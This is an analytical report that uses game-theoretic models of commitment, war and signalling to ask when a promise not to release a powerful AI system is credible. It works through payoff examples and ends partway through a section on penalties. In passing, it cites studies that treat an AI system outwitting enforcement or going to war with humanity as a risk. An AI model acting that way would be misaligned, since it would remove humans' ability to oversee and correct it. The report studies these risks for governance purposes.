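# Can a promise not to release a powerful AI system be credible? Two-party models and the evidence

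## The two parties, the promise and what makes it credible

A developer or state that has built a powerful AI system sometimes promises to keep it in controlled testing rather than let others use it. Whether anyone should believe that promise is an example of the commitment problem, which economists and political scientists have studied for about seventy years, mostly in connection with war, arms control and contracts. In a commitment problem, two parties would both do better if one of them could credibly promise to hold back, but the promise isn't credible because that party will later have a reason to break it.

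In this report, the holder is the party that controls the system, and the counterpart is the party that its release would harm. Release means making the system available for use outside controlled testing. This includes opening it to everyone, admitting selected users, and handing over its weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy. A counterpart that does not trust the promise can take preventive action, a burdensome step such as regulation, sanctions, sabotage or, between states, war.

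### A developer and a government, a state and its rival

In June 2026 the US government had security concerns about OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6. According to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), the company planned to share the model at first only with a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In a case like this, the developer controls the weights and the servers. It wants revenue and a lead over its competitors, and it fears a government order that would deprive it of both. That fear has some basis, because in the same month the government ordered Anthropic, another developer, to restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models immediately, according to *Anthropic tells California governor courts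 should be able to block risky AI* (CNA, 2026). The Commerce Department later lifted the order. The government controls no model of its own. It fears what others might do with one, and it can intervene, but doing so also deprives domestic firms and its own agencies of a useful tool.

The other case has higher stakes, and no court can enforce the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States acquires powerful AI well before its rivals do. A rival might then fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. If the rival expected the United States to use that advantage to end its existence as a sovereign country, which Patell and Guest call trampling, it might start a preventive war, even at some risk of nuclear escalation.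 Such a war would badly harm the United States even if it won, so both sides would gain from a believable American promise of restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but the rival's fear of it is enough to create the danger. They discuss how a state uses a powerful AI system rather than whether it releases one, but a state that hands the system to its armed forces or intelligence services has released it to selected users.

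The cases also overlap, because a foreign government may treat a private laboratory's model as an instrument of the state where the laboratory is based, whatever the legal position. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

### Intention, promise and commitment

A company that says "We have no plans to release this model" is describing its present intention. It can say this truthfully, later change its mind and release the model without breaking its word. If it says "We will not release this model", it has made a promise, which releasing the model would break. Neither statement removes the option to release or attaches a penalty to it. A commitment is a step that does one or the other. For example, the company could place a large deposit with a third party that it forfeits if it releases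 the model.

People often treat a promise and a binding commitment as the same thing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, rightly separates messages from the other player from signed contracts. Yet one of its message templates describes the other player as "confirming their commitment" to an action when that player has only sent a message. Patell and Guest use "commitment" for any pledge and rely on the adjective "credible" to make the distinction.

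The narrower sense of commitment used here comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). He counted manoeuvres as commitments if they left no way of backing out (a driver going too fast to stop), passed the final decision to somebody with their own reasons to carry it out, or simply raised the penalty for backing out. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the stock example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The driver gains by having fewer options, which seems odd at first. In 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quoted his own early formula for this: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

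In an October 2026 letter to the governor of California, Anthropic proposed that officials should have the right to go to court to stop a model's release if their review shows it to be seriously dangerous. The letter illustrates the difference between stating a position and committing to it, because it does not bind Anthropic or anyone else. A statute creating that right would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, but US senators had debated a similar power in September and, as CNA reported at the end of October, had not moved it forward.

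### A reason to keep it when the time comes

Schelling's analysis of promises grew out of his analysis of threats. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he considers a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The union does not want to strike, either before the employer answers or afterwards. Even a sincere threat is effective only if the union can arrange or display its incentives so that striking would be the better choice once the employer has refused.

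The same holds for promises, which people need, in Schelling's account, whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. His example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise silence and might mean it, but both men know that he will have every reason to talk once he is free. They may search desperately for a way to bind him to his promise and find none. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit some disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, to give the kidnapper something to hold over him. The law solves this problem for corporations by giving them the right to be sued, without which nobody would lend to them.

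An important difference for AI is that a successful threat never has to be carried out, while a successful promise has to be kept after the other side has acted. Once the kidnapper opens the door, or the government drops its plan to regulate, whoever made the promise has the chance to cheat. Schelling (1980) described a similar case, in which a nation on the threshold of "an absolutely potent surprise-attack weapon" might want to forswear it, "if there is any possible way to do so", to head off a desperate last-minute strike by an enemy.

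A promise is credible if keeping it will be in the holder's interest when the time comes, so that the counterpart can rationally rely on it. This test is stricter than whether the promise is believed. Patell and Guest, who define credibility by what adversaries believe, acknowledge that people may trust a pledge that fails the game theorist's test. A promise can also pass the test and still be doubted. Schelling asks how a prisoner tortured for secrets he does not have could convince his captors that he does not have them, and a holder with no desire to release the system may face a milder version of the same problem.

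Even goodwill towards the other party does not guarantee that a promise is credible. In one game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a defender has an AI adviser that learns which of two equally likely states of the world holds and can reveal it privately to the defender. The attacker knows that the adviser knows. A binding policy of silence would be valuable in this game. Without one, silence is not credible, because the adviser wants to help the defender, and once it knows the state, revealing it always helps the defender guess right.

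### Equilibrium and type

Game theorists test a promise by asking whether keeping it is part of an equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of everyone's behaviour in which each player does as well as possible given what the others are predicted to do. For example, two drivers who both keep to the right are in a Nash equilibrium.

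This test does not rule out empty threats or promises. Suppose a parent tells a child that bad behaviour will cancel a holiday the family has already paid for. The child behaves, the parent never has to cancel, and each is responding well to the other. But if the child misbehaved, the parent would still go on the holiday because the booking is non-refundable. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring every player's choice to be best from each point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. The way to find one is to reason back from the last move. For a promise not to release, that means first asking what the holder would prefer once the counterpart has relied on the promise, and then asking whether the counterpart should rely on it.

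Often the counterpart cannot answer that question, because it does not know what the holder wants. A player's type is the set of characteristics that only that player knows, and the one that matters most here is whether the holder would gain from release. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends the same requirement to games with private types. Players' choices must be best given their beliefs, and their beliefs must follow from observed choices where possible. For example, if a used-car seller refuses a mechanic's inspection, the buyer thinks worse of the car and offers less, and the seller takes that into account when refusing.

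An observer can learn a party's type from its choice only if other types would have chosen differently. If every job applicant writes "fluent Portuguese" on the form, the employer can't tell who is fluent, and the equilibrium is called pooling. If only the fluent applicants agree to be interviewed in Portuguese, the employer can tell, and the equilibrium is called separating. A bare promise not to release a system is like the entry on the form, because a holder that intends to release can make it just as easily. Costly signals are meant to separate the types, as the interview does. They either tie the holder's hands, so that it loses something only if it breaks the promise, or sink a cost at once.

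These tools owe a good deal to Schelling's problem. According to Myerson, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the theory of games with private information and of games played in stages, took up the subject after reading Schelling. Selten said in 1964 that the game theory of the day assumed away the difficulty of committing oneself.

### Why withholding is never finished

A promise to do something, such as repay a debt, ends once it is carried out, and the other party no longer needs to rely on trust. A promise not to release an AI system is never completed in this way. The holder must decide every day not to release the system and could break the promise in an afternoon. After a year of withholding, the system is as ready for release as it was at the start. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving way on any given day.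 The promise then has about a 69 per cent chance of lasting one year and about a 33 per cent chance of lasting three.

The holder's reasons also change. Officials and executives leave, those who remain change their aims, and competitors catch up. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of a new model by at least six weeks. In remarks quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026), he called this "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This was a delay in training, not release, but a developer withholding a finished model faces the same time pressure.

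Schelling's usual remedy for mistrust is to divide a promise into small parts. Two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can pay in small alternating instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. A promise to withhold a model is hard to divide this way because days of restraint don't add up as payments do, and on the last day the counterpart still stands to lose everything it stood to lose on the first. Another of Schelling's remedies fits better. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness, so that a single act replaces a promise they would have to keep forever. Deleting a model's weights would be the equivalent, provided the counterpart could be sure that no copy survived.

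The contrast is weaker if release can be reversed or the promise can be temporary. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can cut off access again, though it can't undo what users did in the meantime. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, for instance because the rival has caught up.

### Who decides

"Two-party control" can describe two arrangements. Under sole control, the holder decides alone, and the counterpart can only persuade it, penalise it or take preventive action. Under joint consent, nothing is released until both agree. If the holder can withdraw the counterpart's veto at any time, the decision is still the holder's. In the GPT-5.6 episode, the government approved customers one at a time, which looked like joint consent, but the executive order behind it called for companies to submit their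 models voluntarily. Dent (2026) had reported three weeks earlier, in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, that OpenAI would comply.

Sole control is the main case here because the counterpart has to rely on the holder's promise. A counterpart with a real veto can refuse a release, so it needs to worry about whether the holder can bypass the veto, not whether the holder will keep its word. The parties can also move from one arrangement to another. Schelling describes two neighbours who each control dynamite in the other's basement and who look for safety in "some arrangement of electric switches and detonators". A mutual veto over release would be a similar arrangement.

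Little formal work addresses this exact question. Patell and Guest write that restraint "has received little research effort thus far", and they adapt their own models from James Fearon's work on signalling in crises and Robert Powell's on preventive war. They had to reverse Fearon's setup, in which a state wants to show that it would fight, because their state wants to show that it would not. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is one of the few papers to model an AI release decision directly, with a leading laboratory that may commit itself. It takes its figures for AI capabilities from published tests of attack and defence in cybersecurity. Before trusting a promise to wait, a counterpart would most want to know how much the laboratory loses by delaying. Those losses differ between laboratories and are not directly observable, so the paper tries a range of values to find where the leader's decision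 is close.

Related work covers parts of this problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list difficulty in making credible commitments as one of seven factors that can make interactions with and between AI systems go wrong. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) studies humans who may halt an AI system because it cannot credibly promise to behave, which leaves both sides worse off. Any mechanism that binds the system has to keep working even though the system may one day be able to outwit the enforcement, so the best time to agree on one is while humans still have leverage. The same timing problem arises with a holder that expects its AI system to make the holder much stronger.

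The rest of the analysis has to borrow from models of war, arms control and AI races. These models fit two rival states better than they fit a company and its government, which can use courts, contracts and licences.

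## The equilibrium when both sides know the payoffs

A game with two players and three moves can show the problem. The holder promises not to release the system. The counterpart then either accepts the promise or takes preventive action. If it accepts, the holder either withholds the system or releases it. Both sides know all the payoffs, so neither can bluff about what it wants. The game is hypothetical, and the example numbers serve only to keep the arithmetic easy.

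| Outcome | Holder | Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart accepts, holder withholds | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Counterpart accepts, holder releases | G | −L | (4, −10) |
| Counterpart takes preventive action | −k | −c | (−3, −2) |

G is the holder's gain from release and L is the counterpart's loss from it. Preventive action lowers the holder's payoff by k and the counterpart's by c. L is greater than c, because otherwise the counterpart would accept a release rather than act, and the promise wouldn't matter to it.

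### Solving the game backward

The holder moves last. If the counterpart has accepted, the holder gets 4 by releasing the system and 0 by withholding it, so it releases. The counterpart foresees this and expects to lose 10 by accepting but only 2 by acting, so it acts. The result is (−3, −2), which is worse for both than a kept promise. The promise has no effect, because the holder would face the same choice between 0 and 4 if it had said nothing.

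Being able to release the system therefore leaves the holder 3 worse off. Without that option, the counterpart would accept and the holder would get 0, so the holder should be willing to sacrifice up to 3 to lose it. The holder never receives the 4 it would get from a release, because the counterpart acts first. Making preventive action more painful for the holder doesn't help. If k were 30 instead of 3, the holder would fear preventive action more, but by the time it decides whether to release, the counterpart has already given up its chance to act. A threat of regulation deters release only if the government can still carry it out afterwards, in which case it works as a penalty.

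Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a similar problem in economic policy, which economists now call time inconsistency. In their inflation example, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. Once people have formed their expectations, the government gains by adding some inflation. People anticipate this, so the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at every date, given past decisions and assuming the government will choose in the same way later. In this example, the consistent policy is worse than stable prices even for a government that cares about the future, because a government choosing today has no incentive to consider how the prospect of its choice affected people yesterday. The holder is in the same position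 at its last move, since the prospect of release can no longer provoke the counterpart into acting.

The parallel with Kydland and Prescott breaks down because their government wants exactly what its citizens want. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this made the result surprising, since complaints about a greedy despot are easy to explain, but here the problem arises even in a society of identical households. A kinder government would therefore not solve it. In the release game, a holder that counted at least 40 per cent of the counterpart's loss as its own would have no reason to break its promise, because that share of the loss would be at least 4, enough to offset its gain of 4 from release. The counterpart would still have to know this about the holder, and in practice it often doesn't.

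### What a penalty or a payment has to cover

Suppose the holder loses m if it breaks the promise. Release is then worth G − m, so the holder has no reason to release if m is at least G. In the example, G is 4, so the penalty must be at least 4. With a penalty of 3, the holder still gains 1 from release, so it releases and the counterpart acts, as they would with no penalty. If the holder expects to escape the penalty half the time, the penalty must be at least 8. If the penalty is large enough, the holder keeps the promise in equilibrium and never incurs the penalty.

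The penalty for breaking the promise has to match what release is worth when the holder is able to release the system, which may be much more than it was worth when the holder made the promise. Patell and Guest raise this as a problem for an American promise of restraint. If powerful AI brought massive economic growth, sums that are very large today might seem trivial later. They conclude that the penalty would have to exceed what even a highly aggressive United States would expect to gain, which may be far more than the damage a government's reputation usually suffers when it breaks its word.

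The counterpart might instead pay the holder to withhold the system. Payment in advance gives the holder no reason to withhold, since it could keep the money and release the system anyway. The payment therefore has to come after the holder has withheld, and it has to be at least 4. Although the counterpart would lose 10 from a release, it will pay no more than 2 because it can take preventive action for 2, so no payment is acceptable to both sides.

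A kept promise would save the two parties 5 in total. At the outset, the holder would settle for much less than 4, and would even pay up to 3 itself to avoid preventive action. But by the end it no longer fears preventive action and can gain 4 by releasing, so what it would have settled for earlier doesn't matter. A payment can still provide part of the incentive to withhold. A penalty of 3 is not enough alone, but if the counterpart also pays 1 on delivery, the holder gets 1 whether it withholds or releases, so it has no reason to release.

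If preventive action costs the counterpart 5 instead of 2, any price between 4 and 5 suits both sides. But the holder could release the system at any time, so the counterpart has to keep paying. It can do so in yearly instalments. If both sides value a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment this year, 0.4 a year for ever, starting now, is worth 4 today. The holder would then always lose as much in future payments by releasing the system as it would gain. The counterpart has a reason to keep paying as long as acting would cost it 5. If it finds a way to act for less than 4, it will stop paying and the bargain will fail.

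Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a state may attack an enemy it is able to deter, because deterrence costs money every year and a successful attack would end the expense. His example is President Eisenhower's 1953 letter about staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union to deter it. If the cost continued indefinitely, Eisenhower wrote, it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell stresses that Eisenhower seems to have believed deterrence would work.

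### Income that ends with release

The holder may also keep its promise because doing so brings in income that release would end. For example, a government might buy services from a developer only while the developer keeps its strongest model in testing. Let b be the income in each period, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the holder puts on the next period relative to this one. The income is then worth b + δb + δ²b + … = b/(1−δ), and the promise can hold if this is at least G. With b = 1 and G = 4, δ has to be at least 0.75. At δ = 0.7, the income is worth only about 3.3, so the holder releases the system to get 4.

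δ depends on how likely the arrangement is to last as well as on the holder's patience. Suppose the holder would weight next year at 0.8 if it were sure that the purchases would continue, but there is a 10 per cent chance each year that they will stop for an unrelated reason such as a budget cut. The effective weight is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the promise fails even though nobody's intentions have changed.

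When the condition holds, the counterpart can reasonably trust the holder, but distrust is also an equilibrium. If the holder expects the counterpart to act next year whatever happens, it has no future income to protect and will release now. Knowing this, the counterpart acts now. Two pairs of players with identical payoffs could therefore end up in opposite equilibria if their expectations differ.

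For repetition to deter a release, the injured party must also still be able to punish the holder afterwards. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The threat of retaliation can't keep the peace, however long they expect to know each other, because whoever is shot will be dead. Patell and Guest make a similar point about a rival that a powerful AI system might leave unable to respond. A government that buys from a developer is in a much better position, since it can still cancel its contracts after a release. The income argument is therefore weakest for the most damaging releases, which could leave the injured party unable to punish the holder.

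### A date after which release pays

Now suppose both sides know that the income will stop in year ten, perhaps because a contract ends, so that the holder will do better by releasing from then on. The holder would release in year ten, so the counterpart would act at the start of that year. In year nine, the holder would then get 4 by releasing, or 1 by withholding, followed by preventive action the next year. It would release, and the counterpart, foreseeing this, would act at the start of year nine. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the counterpart acts in year one and the outcome is again (−3, −2).

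The holder may not want to release early. With δ at 0.9, releasing now is worth 4, while earning 1 this year and releasing next year is worth 4.6. The holder would willingly wait until year ten if the counterpart took no preventive action. It releases early only because it expects the counterpart to take such action, and the counterpart acts early only because it expects a release.

A temporary promise can avoid this if it lasts until release is no longer harmful enough to make the counterpart want to act. Suppose that by year ten the counterpart's defences have improved, so that release would lower its payoff by 1 and acting would lower it by 2. The counterpart then has no reason to act in year ten, so the holder has no reason to release in year nine, and the promise holds for the whole period.

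The argument also depends on both sides knowing when the income will stop. As Kydland and Prescott note, reasoning backward has to start from a final period. If the income might stop in any year and nobody knows which, the risk lowers δ, as the budget cut did, and the promise can survive. Announcing an end date may therefore damage the promise more than a constant small risk that it will end.

The best-known example of unravelling comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who in 1972 imagined a single owner of all the land in the United States. McAfee and Wiseman (2004), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, explain his reasoning. The owner sells some land at the monopoly price, then repeatedly lowers the price to sell more to the remaining buyers. Buyers expect this and wait, so the owner has to start at a price close to her costs. Coase's remedy was to rent the land instead.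 A landlord who lowers the rent has to lower it for existing tenants too, so she has a reason to keep it high. A developer could imitate this by promising its early customers a refund if it later opens the system to everyone.

Real sellers seem to resist the temptation to cut prices better than Coase predicted. Alex Tabarrok and Tim Groseclose tested his conjecture on e-books, which are a good test because they last forever, cost little to supply and are easy to reprice. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) that prices start well above cost and don't fall steadily, and that sales continue over many periods. The two economists disagree about why. Tabarrok thinks firms find it easier to commit to a price than theorists suppose, though he concedes he has no worked-out theory of this. Groseclose prefers a model in which people who don't buy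 today turn to another book or the library and never come back. Only Tabarrok's explanation would apply to a holder's promise, because the counterpart can't escape the harm from a release by going elsewhere. The e-book evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that promises always unravel completely, though it provides little support for trusting any particular holder.

McAfee and Wiseman found another way for the seller to keep some of her profit. In their model, she faces a very small cost of building the capacity to sell quickly, such as a larger factory or more sales staff. Under a standard assumption about demand, she then keeps at least 29.8 per cent of the full monopoly profit, where otherwise she would make almost nothing. Near the end, so few buyers are left that extra capacity isn't worth even its small cost, so buyers know that sales will be slow and prices will fall slowly.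 I doubt that small obstacles would help a holder as much. The land seller's remaining gain shrinks with each sale until a small cost outweighs it, but a holder can collect the whole of G at once by releasing the system, so a cost smaller than G doesn't stop it. A shortage of servers might slow a public launch, but handing over the weights requires very little capacity.

### Giving up the chance to act

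In the models of war, the counterpart fears a rival that is becoming stronger. Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers is a commitment problem that arises even if both sides know everything about each other. A rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either gives in or goes to war, which settles the matter for good. The rising state can't bind itself to make modest demands later, when it will be stronger.

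Suppose the disputed territory yields 1 a year and both states weight next year at δ = 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. The rising state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on. By Fearon's formula, war is rational for the declining state if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1−δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later and c is what war costs the declining state. With these numbers, the declining state attacks if war would cost it less than 4, even if the rising state offers it everything the territory yields this year.

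Fearon emphasises that the declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. Before the First World War, for instance, Russia might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that it wouldn't push too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

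In the release game, release would benefit the holder from the first day, so the holder doesn't need to grow stronger first. Powell's analysis of first-strike advantages shows why the problem is still closely related to that of shifting power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so waiting itself shifts power. Similarly, a counterpart that accepts a promise gives up its chance to act.

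Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from an agreement. In symbols, it breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what each side can secure without the other's agreement, B is the total available to share, and t is the current period. We can apply this to the release game, ignoring discounting. Before the counterpart accepts, it can hold the holder to −3. After it accepts, the holder can secure 4, so the shift is 7. A kept promise is worth 0 in total and preventive action is worth −5, so the surplus is 5. The shift is larger and no deal is possible. If c is 5 instead of 2, the surplus is 8 and a deal becomes possible, just as it did with payments. The holder's cost k appears on both sides and cancels out, so the result depends only on whether G is greater than c.

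One solution is therefore to reduce G. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between AI systems and humanity, and proposes capping increases in AI capabilities for a similar reason. Its two parties are different, but a holder could also build a less capable system, which would make release worth less to it. If that reduced G from 4 to 2, a counterpart with c = 2 could afford to pay for restraint.

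The comparison with war is limited because war in these models settles the division permanently, while a government that doesn't regulate this year can still regulate next year. It may also be able to order a developer to shut down a hosted system. The government therefore gives up less by accepting a promise than the base game assumes, unless the holder could hand over the weights.

The result changes if rival states can divide territory into small pieces. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which each piece of land makes its owner slightly stronger. If strength rises smoothly with territory, the states never fight. The stronger side takes a little at a time, each time leaving the other indifferent between giving in and fighting. War becomes possible when one piece, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in strength. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of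 what is at stake, war is certain only if the jump raises the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. By analogy, a developer that admits a few more customers every month may never provoke preventive action, even if the counterpart would have acted to stop the same release all at once. The counterpart could avoid this by deciding in advance how many customers are too many, but it would then have a commitment problem of its own.

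### When both sides want to drop the promise

Suppose the holder faces a penalty of 4 for releasing the system, and the counterpart can waive it. While the counterpart would lose 10 from a release, the power to waive is harmless, because the holder would pay at most 4 for a waiver and the counterpart would want at least 10. If the expected loss later falls to 3, perhaps because defences have improved, any price between 3 and 4 makes both better off, and they will agree to a release. The promise never to release therefore holds only as long as the counterpart would lose more from a release than the holder would gain.

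A counterpart that bears the whole loss has little reason to object to this. It becomes a problem when others bear part of the loss. If a government bears only 3 of a total loss of 10, it will sell the waiver and leave the public with the other 7.

The holder can also increase the government's losses from refusing a release. In an example of Kydland and Prescott's, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. People would stay away if they believed that it would never build levees there. But they know that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A developer could similarly sign up customers and build data centres for a system it has promised to withhold. Suppose that the government would by then lose 12 by blocking the release, through lost jobs and failed suppliers, but only 10 by allowing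 it. It will consent to the release. A government that sees this coming will take preventive action at the start, at a loss of 2, even though the penalty looked large enough.

Coase's land seller has the same difficulty, because she and the remaining buyers both want each price cut. The earlier buyers lose, but they have already paid and have no say. In the release game, the party that relied on the promise may still be able to refuse, which gives it some protection unless the holder has made refusing too harmful to it.

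Taking away the right to waive the penalty would prevent these deals, but it would also block releases that had become good for everyone. Kydland and Prescott's example suggests a narrower solution, since a law against building on the flood plain would stop people from creating the situation in which the government gives in. A developer could similarly be banned from taking orders for the withheld system or building the capacity to serve it. The two sides could also agree on the conditions for release, such as which defences have to be in place, at the start, when preventive action is still easy and the counterpart can refuse without losing much.

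## When only the holder knows its own intentions

So far the counterpart has known exactly what release is worth to the holder, but in practice it has to guess. A government can estimate what a launch would earn a developer, but it can't see how much the directors fear a disaster or how badly they want to beat a competitor. Suppose that some holders gain G from release while others gain nothing. Patell and Guest call a party that would gain "aggressive" and one that would not "restrained". We use the same terms here, although an aggressive developer may only want revenue. The holder knows its own type, but the counterpart knows only that the holder is aggressive with probability β. A restrained holder gains nothing by breaking its promise, so we assume that it keeps it.

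### How much doubt the counterpart can tolerate

If the counterpart accepts the promise, it loses L when the holder is aggressive and nothing when the holder is restrained, so on average it loses βL. Preventive action costs it c for certain. It therefore accepts if βL is no more than c, or

β ≤ c/L

With the base values c = 2 and L = 10, the threshold is 0.2. A counterpart that sees a 15 per cent chance of an aggressive holder expects to lose 1.5 by accepting, which is less than c, so it accepts. At 25 per cent it expects to lose 2.5, which is more than c, so it acts. Setting β to 1 gives the earlier game, in which both sides knew the payoffs.

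The threshold falls as release becomes more harmful. If L were 100 and c still 2, the counterpart would act if it saw a 3 per cent chance that the holder was aggressive. The threshold rises with the cost of preventive action, so a rival state that could protect itself only by starting a war might tolerate far more doubt than a government that could refuse a licence. If L were 100 and war raised c to 40, the rival would accept the promise unless it put that chance above 40 per cent.

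Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States will get one, and that the country would use this advantage to trample others. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, it puts the danger at one in eight. That is below the base threshold, so the rival accepts, whereas one certain of all three would act.

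Uncertainty doesn't help everyone, though. If β is 0.1, the counterpart accepts and expects to lose 1. If it could discover the holder's type, it would act only against aggressive holders and expect to lose 0.2, which is 0.8 less. An aggressive holder benefits from the counterpart's uncertainty, getting 4 instead of −3. If β is 0.3, the counterpart acts against every holder, and seven times in ten it harms one that would have kept its word. Uncertainty is better for peace than a confident belief that the holder is aggressive, but the counterpart would always rather know the holder's type, and when β is above the threshold, a restrained holder would also prefer that the counterpart knew.

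### Why a bare promise changes nothing

A restrained holder facing a counterpart with β at 0.3 would like to say that it is restrained. But if the counterpart believed this, an aggressive holder would say it too, because being believed is worth 7 to it (a gain of 4 instead of a loss of 3). Both types therefore make the promise. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a holder who has promised is aggressive as

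β × 1 / [β × 1 + (1 − β) × 1] = β

where each 1 is the probability that a holder of that type makes the promise. The counterpart has learned nothing. Economists call costless statements of this sort cheap talk. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same argument about states that want to look tough. If their opponents believed every claim of toughness, weak states would make the claim as well.

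Cheap talk can be informative. As Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, the economists Crawford and Sobel found that it can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are more closely aligned. A pilot can rely on a co-pilot's word alone because both want to land safely. In the release game, every holder wants the counterpart to accept, but the counterpart wants to accept only restrained holders, so it can't tell from what a holder says whether that holder is restrained.

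Threats have an advantage over promises here, because making a threat can be dangerous even when it is only words. In an example from Slantchev's work on military threats, only a quarter of possible defenders would fight, but half would threaten to. The rest keep quiet because a threat might lead to war. A challenger who hears a threat therefore raises its estimate that the defender would fight from 25 to 50 per cent. A state that hears a threat may also strike first or look for new allies, which gives the speaker another reason not to threaten idly. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, discusses a case from Bismarck's time that theories of costly signals fail to explain. Afterwards, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. A promise not to release a system instead encourages the counterpart to relax, which is what an aggressive holder wants.

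Patell and Guest nevertheless think that diplomacy provides some evidence, especially if officials keep stressing the same benign goals for a long time. In the game, this can be true only if an aggressive government finds it harder to stay consistent than a restrained one does. Suppose an aggressive government gives itself away half the time, through a leak or a careless speech, and a restrained government never does. If β starts at 0.3 and the government doesn't give itself away, the counterpart revises β to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, which is just low enough for it to accept. A single press statement provides very little evidence, because the evidence comes from the difficulty of lying consistently.

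### The signalling games in *Demonstrating Restraint*

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper contain four small games in which a party tries to do better than cheap talk. The games model a state's use of a decisive advantage, so applying their results to the release of an AI system is an extension. However, the two problems have the same structure, and the symbols correspond closely.

| In Patell and Guest's games | In the release game |
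|---|---|
| State A, which will gain the advantage | Holder |
| State B, which might suffer from it | Counterpart |
| Exploiting the advantage | Release |
| Preventive conflict | Preventive action |
| V_D, the aggressive state's gain | G |
| V_B, the other state's loss | L |
| c, the cost of conflict to each state | k for the holder, c for the counterpart |
| π, the chance that State A is restrained | 1 − β |
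| m, the size of the signal | m |

Chance first determines the holder's type, which only the holder learns. The holder then chooses the size of its signal, m. The counterpart sees the signal and either takes preventive action, which ends the game, or accepts. If it accepts, the holder acquires its new power and decides whether to use it. The main difference from the earlier game with a penalty is that the holder now chooses m, so its choice might reveal something about its type.

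The four games use four kinds of cost that Quek (2020) derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. If the United States builds a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend, the construction is a sunk cost, which it bears now whatever happens. Running the base is an instalment cost, which it bears later whatever happens. A leader who makes a public pledge ties his hands, because he bears a cost later only if he breaks it. The sender bears a reducible cost now but can partly recover it by doing as it said. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it carries out a threat to fight. His paper is mainly about threats, so his sender usually recovers the cost by going to war. In Patell and Guest's version, the sender recovers it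 by showing restraint, as with a refundable deposit.

The games differ only in when the holder pays m. In the release game's notation, these are the holder's payoffs:

| Signal | Counterpart acts | Holder releases | Holder withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −k | G − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −k − m | G − m | −m |
| Instalment cost | −k | G − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | −k − m | G − m | 0 |

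For a restrained holder, G is zero. In all four games, the counterpart gets −c if it acts, −L if the holder releases and 0 if the holder withholds.

### Penalties and deposits

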